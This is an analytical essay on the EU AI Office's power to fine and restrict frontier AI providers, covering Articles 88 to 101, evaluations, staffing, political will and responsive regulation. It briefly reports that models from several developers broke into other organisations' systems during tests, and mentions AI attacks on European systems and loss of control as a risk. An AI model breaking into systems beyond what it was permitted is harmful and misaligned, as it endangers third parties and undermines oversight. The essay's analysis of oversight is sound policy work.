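# Can the EU AI Office credibly sanction American and Chinese frontier AI developers?

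## The AI Office, the companies it supervises and what makes a sanction credible

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A shorter part, Chapter V, concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and form part of many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

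Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine the companies behind such models and restrict the models' access to the European market. It does this through its AI Office. The most capable models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, and it is uncertain whether they have much reason to fear the AI Office. The Act's influence outside Europe depends partly on whether they do.

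### What the Act requires of model providers

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider, meaning a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic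 risk.

The AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, so it reaches a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou with no European office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market once it becomes available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service, inside an app or through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). Most providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act.

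Under Article 55, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. They must evaluate the models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among these risks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These duties are harder to police than the documentation duties. Anyone can see whether a company has published a training summary, but competent people disagree on the technical judgement of whether it has done enough about loss of control.

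A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would exceed that threshold in under twelve days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present systemic risk, as the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its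 own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, and it can move the threshold as technology changes. These rules depend on companies reporting honestly, since outsiders can usually only estimate how much computation a developer used.

### The timetable and the companies

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission gained the powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 111*. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change the August 2026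 start of enforcement, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed on 3 August 2026.

The extra time for older models matters less because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, replace their products quickly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 both came out after the August 2025 cut-off. The AI Office also acted soon, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

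Most of the main providers are American. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google and Meta in Silicon Valley, and Amazon and Microsoft in the Seattle area. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, is also American. The Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek, both in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI in Beijing. The best-known European provider is Mistral AI, in Paris. An enforcement campaign against the leading developers would fall almost entirely on foreign companies, whatever the Commission intended.

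### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office placed it within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. It has little separate legal existence, since the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission. References to the AI Office in the Act mean the Commission, as Springlex's annotated text of *Article 88* shows.

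The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and more than 125 staff. Enforcement appears to belong mainly to two units, AI Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, judging by where the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) planned to put new enforcement recruits. The others deal with areas such as robotics, innovation policy and health. The AI Office has had this mix of duties since its founding decision, which charged it with investigating infringements as well as speeding up the roll-out of trustworthy AI and contributing to the EU's competitiveness.

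The AI Office investigates, tests models and prepares cases, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. Its 27 commissioners, one from each member state, are collectively responsible for its decisions, so the commissioners for trade and industry have a say in whether an American company is fined. The Commission has many other dealings with Washington and Beijing to consider, whereas an independent regulator could in principle decide such a case on the evidence alone.

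Each member state must have a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. If a national authority is investigating a recruitment tool, for example, and needs information about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission to use its powers. The AI Office also supervises products that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI products that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that coercive measures on a member state's territory still require coordination with national authorities.

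Joel Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in this centralisation. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, relies on national authorities, whose uneven resources and inconsistent practice have slowed its enforcement. Chapter V avoids that problem, but if the Commission hesitates, no other authority can impose the fine.

### The Code of Practice

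The duties in the Act are broad, and a company could reasonably ask what counts as adequate risk mitigation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and most large providers signed, but Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, at least until formal European standards exist, while other providers must demonstrate compliance by some other adequate means. The Future of Life Institute stresses that signing creates no legal presumption of conformity. The Commission has offered signatories "increased trust" and supervision focused on whether they keep to the Code, and non-signatories, as Christoph notes, can expect more requests for information. The Code also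 helps the AI Office, since a missed commitment is easier to prove than a failure to meet a general duty. But the Commission fines breaches of the Act, not of the Code, so it would still have to connect the missed commitment to an article of the law.

### Why rules need a capable regulator to spread

Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, introduced the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global standards without a treaty. Her original article is Bradford (2012), *The Brussels Effect*; a shorter version, Bradford (2014), *Exporting Standards*, sets out the conditions for the effect. One is regulatory capacity, which means institutions with the expertise, resources and authority to impose sanctions that they need to produce rules and enforce them effectively. The others are a large market, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot move away (consumers, as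 opposed to capital), and products or conduct that a company cannot easily vary between markets.

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can force firms to adjust only if it can impose significant costs on them by excluding those that break its rules. This is consistent with her claim that market forces alone spread EU standards. A company follows the European rule because it would otherwise lose its European customers, and then finds it cheaper to follow the same rule everywhere. If nobody excludes or penalises a company that ignores the rule, it keeps those customers, saves the cost of complying, and has no compliant practice to extend to the rest of the world.

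Two of her qualifications bear on the AI Act. She criticises earlier writers for assuming that a jurisdiction with the capacity to regulate will also have the political will to do so. She also notes that the EU's capacity varies by field and is most extensive in areas such as competition and trade policy. The Commission has fined large American companies under competition law for decades, but it has no such history with frontier AI, and testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires different expertise from proving an abuse of market power.

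### When the threat of a sanction works

A credible sanction is a penalty that its target expects to be imposed, and to hurt, if it breaks the rule. The standard way to make this precise goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Leaving aside conscience and habit, a firm complies when

*C* < *d* × *p* × *S* + *L*

Here *C* is the cost of complying, including any sales or time the firm gives up. *S* is the size of the sanction and *p* is its probability. The factor *d*, between 0 and 1, discounts the sanction for delay. *L* is the present value of the other losses the firm expects from a breach: lawyers' fees, closer supervision, and business customers who avoid a supplier under investigation. Some of these losses come well before any fine and can occur even without one.

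The probability *p* is the product of four others: that the AI Office detects the breach, that it can prove the breach, that the Commission decides to act on the proof, and that the decision survives if the company challenges it in the EU courts in Luxembourg. Because these probabilities are multiplied, moderate doubts at each stage produce a large doubt overall.

Suppose a company has worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine of 3 per cent is €600 million. If each of the four probabilities is 70 per cent, *p* is only about 24 per cent and the expected fine is €144 million. If the fine takes three years to arrive and the company discounts at 10 per cent a year, the expected fine is worth about €108 million today. If the probability that the Commission decides to act then falls to 10 per cent, perhaps because of a trade dispute, and nothing else changes, that value drops to about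 €15 million. These numbers are invented, and assuming the maximum fine overstates the threat, but they show how one unlikely stage can make the threat small even when the others are likely.

Detection depends on information and on people who can interpret it. The AI Office has its own monitoring, complaints from companies that build on the models, a whistleblower channel and alerts from the Scientific Panel. Much of its other information comes from the providers. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which models AI oversight mathematically, treats a provider's auditability and the independent capacity to check it as separate quantities, because more documentation from a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification. Powers to demand information and test models therefore raise the odds of detection and proof only if the AI Office has staff, or outside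 experts, who can notice what a document leaves out.

Good staff help at the later stages too. A careful case file is more likely to survive in court, and a larger team can finish it sooner, which raises *d*. Delay is a particular problem here because a frontier developer may have retired the model before the fine arrives. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first cases against platforms under that law within months, but none led to a fine in the first year.

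Political backing mainly affects the decision to act, though it can also affect the size of a fine. The AI Office's stated preference for dialogue also affects that decision. A European Commission FAQ on its enforcement powers calls compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. This approach may well fix problems faster than litigation would, but it lowers *p* if companies conclude that dialogue will always be enough. The inequality depends on the company's own estimate of each term, and because there have been no fines under Chapter V yet, the first few cases could change those estimates considerably.

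The same threat can also be credible for one duty and not for another. Keeping technical documentation costs a large developer little, and €108 million is ample reason to do it. But if postponing a model's release by a month to reduce a risk cost the company in the example even a tenth of a month's turnover, it would lose about €167 million, and the fine alone would not justify the wait. A developer that would have run the same safety tests without the law has a *C* close to zero, so its compliance is no evidence that it fears the AI Office. It would be better evidence if a company met duties it plainly dislikes.

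## Four judgements on whether the threat is credible

People who follow the AI Office disagree about how much the companies should fear it. Some think the threat became real on the day the powers took effect. Others think the AI Office has too few staff to carry it out, or that the Commission will back down when a case becomes expensive. Commission officials insist the powers are real, but expect to get more from the companies by talking to them first. Many people hold more than one of these views. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk, for example, thinks the AI Office is short of staff but wants it to use its powers straight away.

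### The threat is already real

The EU's official position is that the Act has enough force because a company that neglects its models' risks faces heavy fines or even a ban, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). The argument for this position begins with the Commission's sole power to enforce the rules against model providers. If 27 national authorities shared that power, a developer could hope for a lenient one. A commentator told Euronews (2025) that member states might have "very different political appetites for enforcement", but he was speaking of banned practices, such as some uses of biometric identification, where national authorities handle part of the enforcement.

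The fine also grows with the company. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's estimate.

Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company commits a breach "finable on its own" if it refuses an information request, gives misleading answers or blocks a model evaluation. The AI Office might need years to prove that a developer did too little about loss of control, but it can prove that a developer ignored a request for documents by showing the request and the missed deadline. For breaches of this kind, the probabilities of detection and proof, two of the four that make up *p*, are therefore near 1. A company that answers truthfully for fear of this fine may also give the AI Office evidence for a larger case.

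Righini also writes, "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach." European case law gives this claim some support. *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (Batchelor, Junck and colleagues, 2024) describes a court order against Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The court held that the Commission can require EU subsidiaries to give access to email accounts and data that their parent company keeps overseas. The case did not concern the AI Act, and it involved a company with subsidiaries in Europe, which not every AI developer has. But the court reasoned more broadly that EU law applies to conduct abroad that has significant effects in the EU.

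Lawyers are advising their clients to take the threat of enforcement seriously. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client alert from Wilson Sonsini, recommends that companies decide in advance who will be responsible for a formal request, who will review it and who will check the answers for accuracy. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, adds that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. Still, Wilson Sonsini calls the powers "significant" but their use difficult to predict. The firm notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have pressed for strong enforcement, while the AI Office prefers to begin with dialogue.

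### The office is too small and depends on what companies tell it

Critics of the AI Office's capacity mostly accept that its powers look strong on paper, but doubt whether anyone in Brussels can use them against companies that employ many more AI researchers and know their own models far better. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, concluded in a report summarised by Christoph that the planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, put the number working on enforcement at about 35.

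Christoph thinks the AI Office compares poorly with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which was larger and brought years of experience from competition cases. The AI Office needs people who can assess a frontier model, and few independent evaluators are qualified to do so. Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus has given the Office more to supervise.

The other half of the argument is that the AI Office depends on documents that the providers write themselves. An official with only these documents can check that they are complete and consistent with each other, but cannot tell whether a company ran a dangerous-capability test badly or left out one with unfavourable results. Even direct testing may not be enough. In comments on a draft of the Commission's detailed enforcement rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that testers with only API access to a model will miss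 some systemic risks, and that they need access to its weights (the trained parameters) and the infrastructure it runs on.

If this is right, Righini's point about misleading answers is somewhat weaker. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer only if someone notices that it is misleading. A refusal is easy to punish, so a company with something to hide would do better to answer promptly and at length than to refuse.

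Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Before enforcement began, *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter on whether the Act will protect people in practice, found "good reasons for skepticism" in the law's basic concepts and regulatory architecture. If the chapter is right, more staff would help but would not fix the law's design.

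### Political will decides

Others regard staffing as secondary. For the commissioners, fining a large American company has drawbacks unrelated to AI. Bradford's warning that a capable regulator may lack the will to act applies here. Even a strong case from the AI Office is a weak threat if companies expect the commissioners to set it aside.

The closest account of the Commission's hesitation comes from Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, New York Times reporters who spoke to more than 20 people. In Uuk's summary, they found that von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given that it could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. They also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The first finding is about new regulation, not fines under the existing law, but a commissioner who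 worries about the effects of new regulation has similar reasons to worry about the effects of fines.

American pressure is the most visible of these drawbacks. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of the largest platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A trade agreement does not seem to end such pressure. In an open letter published by AlgorithmWatch (2025), the signatories urged von der Leyen to stand firm and complained that Trump was threatening new tariffs and export controls only a month after a deal that had appeared to leave the EU's digital laws alone. If they are right, the Commission has to consider the risk of retaliation again in every large case.

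Europe also needs these developers' products. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the decision a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The AI Office will find it awkward to threaten to remove a model from the market when European businesses fear losing it. Sceptical members of the European Parliament also note in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

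Pressure also comes from inside the EU, where the Commission has made simplifying its rules a priority. In EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025), 52 organisations, academics and experts warned of growing demands to suspend or delay the Act and its enforcement. Four months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. It spared the rules for general-purpose models, but people who already doubted the Commission's resolve could reasonably wonder what else it would give up.

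In their letter *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), European founders and investors made the same complaint about that law, telling von der Leyen that the promise to enforce it was "still largely unkept". The comparison is useful because the Commission's competition department, which has decades of experience, helps to enforce the Act. If enforcement disappointed there as well, a shortage of expertise is probably not the main explanation. On this view, doubling the size of the AI Office would give the companies little more to fear, because the commissioners would still prefer small fines or modest promises to a dispute with Washington.

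### Cooperation works better than punishment

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers after August 2026. The AI Office itself goes further in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, explaining that its compliance dialogues aim to improve how companies assess and reduce risks, and that in one important way "nothing changes in August", except that the dialogues may intensify. Companies knew this in advance, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* carried the same message before the powers took effect.

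This approach has a respectable theory behind it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. They drew the responses as a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most, forms the base. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, loss of the licence.

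They start from the fact that companies have mixed motives. Some managers obey the law because they think they should, others only when it is profitable, and a regulator usually cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. If it punishes everyone from the start, it spends heavily on litigation and makes willing companies defensive, so they disclose as little as they can. If it only ever persuades, the calculating companies exploit it. A regulator that starts gently and then responds to what the company does avoids both mistakes and learns about the company as it goes.

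Ayres and Braithwaite also drew on game theory. A company and its regulator meet again and again, so a company that cheats gains something now but loses the regulator's goodwill later. Suppose cheating brings a one-off gain *G*, and the tougher treatment that follows costs the company *H*. If *δ*, between 0 and 1, discounts *H* for delay and for the chance that the regulator never reacts, the company has a reason to behave when

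*G* < *δ* × *H*

For an AI developer, *H* might consist of repeated information requests, an intrusive model evaluation and nervous business customers, without any fine. This is why people who favour dialogue can expect good behaviour without many penalties.

The AI Act fits the pyramid fairly well. The AI Office can move from informal dialogue to requests for information, then to model evaluations, then to demands for specific measures, with fines and removal from the market as last resorts. As a middle step, if a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. Binding commitments can change a model's safeguards within months, whereas a fine punishes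 past conduct and may be litigated for years.

The companies like the cooperative tone. Tom Gordon, who runs OpenAI's public policy in the region, told The Next Web that OpenAI had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act. This is compatible with the theory, but a company would say the same if it found the dialogue painless.

The main objection is that dialogue works only if the company believes something worse will follow. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues end in "vague assurances without binding force", providers will draw conclusions about the AI Office's willingness to confront them. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise held that regulators can speak softly when they carry big sticks. They also warned that an agency may find it politically impossible to use a drastic sanction if it has no other serious one. Withdrawing a model that thousands of European firms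 rely on could well be such a sanction, so the threat has to come mostly from milder measures.

### The case for acting early

Christoph's own argument is mostly about timing. In May 2026, before the powers took effect, he argued that the first months of enforcement would determine whether providers took the Code of Practice seriously or treated it as a "voluntary gesture". Companies were deciding how much to spend on compliance without knowing what kind of regulator they faced, so the first cases would shape their plans for years. He again cites the Digital Services Act. In his account, the early proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta led platforms that might have treated the law as a formality to change their behaviour before anyone had paid a fine.

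He identified three early choices that would be revealing. The AI Office could ask every signatory of the Code to show how it was meeting its commitments, which would expose gaps before they became accepted practice, or it could wait for something to go wrong. It could visibly ask more of non-signatories such as Meta, giving them a reason to sign. It could also use its first dialogues to obtain binding commitments and publish them.

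In July 2026, campaigners made a similar case in an open letter to von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed it, the letter called for full use of the powers over models with systemic risk. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament. They asked the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the regime's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". This position leaves room for dialogue but rules out never fining anyone.

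Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the demand on record before the first decisions so that nobody could dismiss it as hindsight. She suggested that a small office concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and perhaps start with cyber risks, without neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible accident yet. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, described a somewhat different expectation, that the AI Office would begin with safety and security problems common to all providers. Asking every provider the same questions makes it harder for a company to complain of unfair treatment, but it leaves less time for any one model.

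By November the AI Office had sent its first requests, and the campaigners' demands had become more specific. The Future Society and CeSIA, two non-profits that work on AI governance and safety, joined Pour Demain in a letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Russell signed again, as did the members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises what they wanted:

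- The Commission should follow its information requests with the rest of the "escalation ladder", from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market.
- The EU should build the capacity to verify what providers declare, for example about their use of computation and their evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations.
- European leaders should back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

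The signatories justified the urgency by citing the dangerous hacking abilities of the latest models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, and attacks by AI systems on European computer systems. They also argued that these measures would benefit European companies. Addressing the letter to heads of government made sense because they can give the Commission money for more staff and political cover for a fine.

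### Objections to the sanctions themselves

Some opponents, including the American government, question the legitimacy of these sanctions and would object even if they were certain to work. According to AlgorithmWatch, Washington accuses the EU of "discriminating" against American companies and of attacking free speech. Even impartial enforcement would fall mainly on American companies, so the size of the fines alone could not settle whether the EU is discriminating. A better test would be whether the Commission treats Mistral, or a Chinese developer, the same way for the same breach.

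American lawyers have raised a broader concern about jurisdiction. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, compares the AI Act's territorial reach to that of the GDPR, under which a European authority can investigate, audit and fine an American company. Companies may also face conflicting demands. The Next Web notes that the White House is asserting its own control over access to frontier models, so American developers now deal with two governments whose thresholds and timelines differ. Defenders of the Act can reply that a company accepts local rules when it chooses to sell in a market, as a foreign carmaker does.

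European industry objects to the harm the rules could do. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, including rules for general-purpose models, because "unclear, overlapping" regulation could damage Europe's competitiveness. The Commission declined to offer a general grace period at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. More than a year later a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists put "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five priorities in The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026). Few European companies train frontier models, so Chapter V fines would rarely hit them directly, but they would suffer if a developer responded by delaying or withdrawing its products in Europe. According to Uuk, Virkkunen's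 answer is that well-designed regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends.

None of this shows that the threat is empty, because a company can think a fine unjust and still expect to pay it. But commissioners who accept the argument about competitiveness are less likely to approve a large fine, and companies that know this will worry less about being fined.

### The facts that would settle the disagreement

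Part of the disagreement is about what the powers cover. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts doubt how far the powers extend, after models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Satariano and Kang found that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If the exemption covers incidents like these, the Commission could not fine anyone for them, even if it had the staff and the will to do so.

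The threat's credibility also depends on whether the AI Office can discover a false or incomplete statement without the company's help. If it can, its dependence on self-declarations matters much less, and Righini's point about misleading answers becomes persuasive again.

Weak capacity will be harder to distinguish from weak political will, because both predict that large fines will not come. The stage at which cases stop should show the difference. A case that stalls because nobody can interpret the documents or test the model points to a lack of expertise. If the AI Office builds a strong case and the commissioners then accept a weak promise during a trade dispute, the problem is political will.

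Deterrence and cooperation are difficult to tell apart because both can produce compliance without fines. The evidence has to come from whether companies have done anything costly that they would not have done anyway, and whether they did it before or after the AI Office turned to its formal powers. Chinese developers with little business or staff in Europe are a useful comparison because they have less to lose from a fine and less to gain from the AI Office's goodwill.

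## The Commission's legal powers and the size of the fines

The Commission's powers over model providers come from Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, and from Article 101 on fines. A procedural regulation of July 2026 fills in the details. Legally, the AI Office can examine almost any part of a model, and the Commission can take it off the market. But the Commission has weaker means of forcing model providers to cooperate than it has against online platforms, and the maximum fine equals about 11 days' turnover.

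### How a case can start

The AI Office can investigate a provider on its own initiative. Under Article 89, downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on another company's model) also have the right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Complainants must identify themselves, show that they qualify and give reasons, and the Commission promises confidentiality. These companies are well placed to notice missing or false documentation, but a start-up whose product runs on one developer's model has good reason not to complain about that developer.

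Other people have no equivalent right. A novelist who believes a developer ignored her copyright opt-out is not a downstream provider, and the European Commission's public complaint form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. She can still write to the AI Office, but the Office has no duty to hear her before dropping the matter. People who work with a provider can report that provider anonymously through the whistleblower tool.

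Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert requires a simple majority of the Panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 of the 60 experts must agree. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, where the member states sit. An alert therefore makes the AI Office more likely to detect a problem, but it does not oblige the Commission to act.

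### Demanding documents and testing the model

Most cases will begin with a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documents that providers must already keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for their answers.

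A provider that ignores any request under Article 91 risks a fine. The newer rules for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model are less strict in this respect. Under those rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can send either a "simple request", which the company may decline, or a formal decision, which it must answer.

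The AI Office can test a model as well as review documents about it. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows this on two grounds. The Office can test a model to check compliance if it has found the information gathered under Article 91 insufficient. It can also test a model with systemic risk, without that finding, to investigate systemic risks. In both cases it must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's approval.

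Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while testers interact with it. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a provider cannot satisfy the request with an interface too slow for thousands of test questions. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the company cannot use the logs to learn what the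 testers were looking for.

A provider that wanted to withhold its model weights could argue that the Commission's implementing regulation goes beyond the Act, which does not mention weights. An implementing regulation may fill in a law's details but not extend it. The argument could delay the AI Office, but it looks weak because the Act's wording is open-ended and explicitly includes source code, which is about as sensitive as weights.

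The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through a public call, from which it may build a standing list, or through ordinary procurement, and it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but none of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would have excluded many of the few people able to test frontier models, since developers are their most obvious clients. A provider's objection can end an appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria, and even then the Commission has discretion, so companies will find it hard to stall an evaluation by objecting.

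### Orders, interim measures and binding commitments

Once the Commission has found a problem, it can "request" that the provider fix it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives.

That provision does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer's documents showed that it had skipped its tests for biological risks, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55 on that evidence alone, but would have to evaluate the model before ordering better safeguards. The AI Office's ability to run evaluations therefore affects what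 the Commission can order as well as what it can detect.

The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is its most drastic measure, but the only precondition is that it be "necessary and appropriate". The EU courts would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) shows that providers have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. An authority must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. Before it acts, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. In principle, the Commission could therefore order a withdrawal within weeks of finishing its investigation.

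In an emergency, the Commission may be able to act even sooner. It can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, on a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The March 2026 draft of the Implementing Regulation provided for them, as the law firm CMS reported in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final version kept them.

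The legal basis for these interim measures is doubtful. Neither Articles 88 to 94 nor Article 101 mentions them. The Commission created them using its powers to set the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and a provider could ask the EU courts to rule that those powers were insufficient. Defying an interim order is also not on Article 101's list of punishable conduct. The Commission might have a stronger legal basis if it used Article 93 and relied on the exception for urgent cases.

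A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering binding commitments. If it breaches them, the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to reopen proceedings. For AI systems, however, the Digital Omnibus makes the breach of a binding commitment punishable in itself. The Commission could try to punish a breach by a model provider under one of the general grounds in Article 101, but an explicit provision would have made this easier.

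The AI Office must also publish its decisions on AI systems, including the company's name and any penalty, but Articles 88 to 94 and 101 contain no such duty for models. If the Commission did not publish a provider's commitments, other developers would learn nothing from them.

### From formal proceedings to a fine

The Commission can request documents, test a model and order measures without opening formal proceedings, which it needs only if it is considering a fine. In those proceedings, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The draft rules allowed only 14 days. Three weeks is still short for a dispute about whether a company tested its model properly, though the Commission can set a longer period or extend it.

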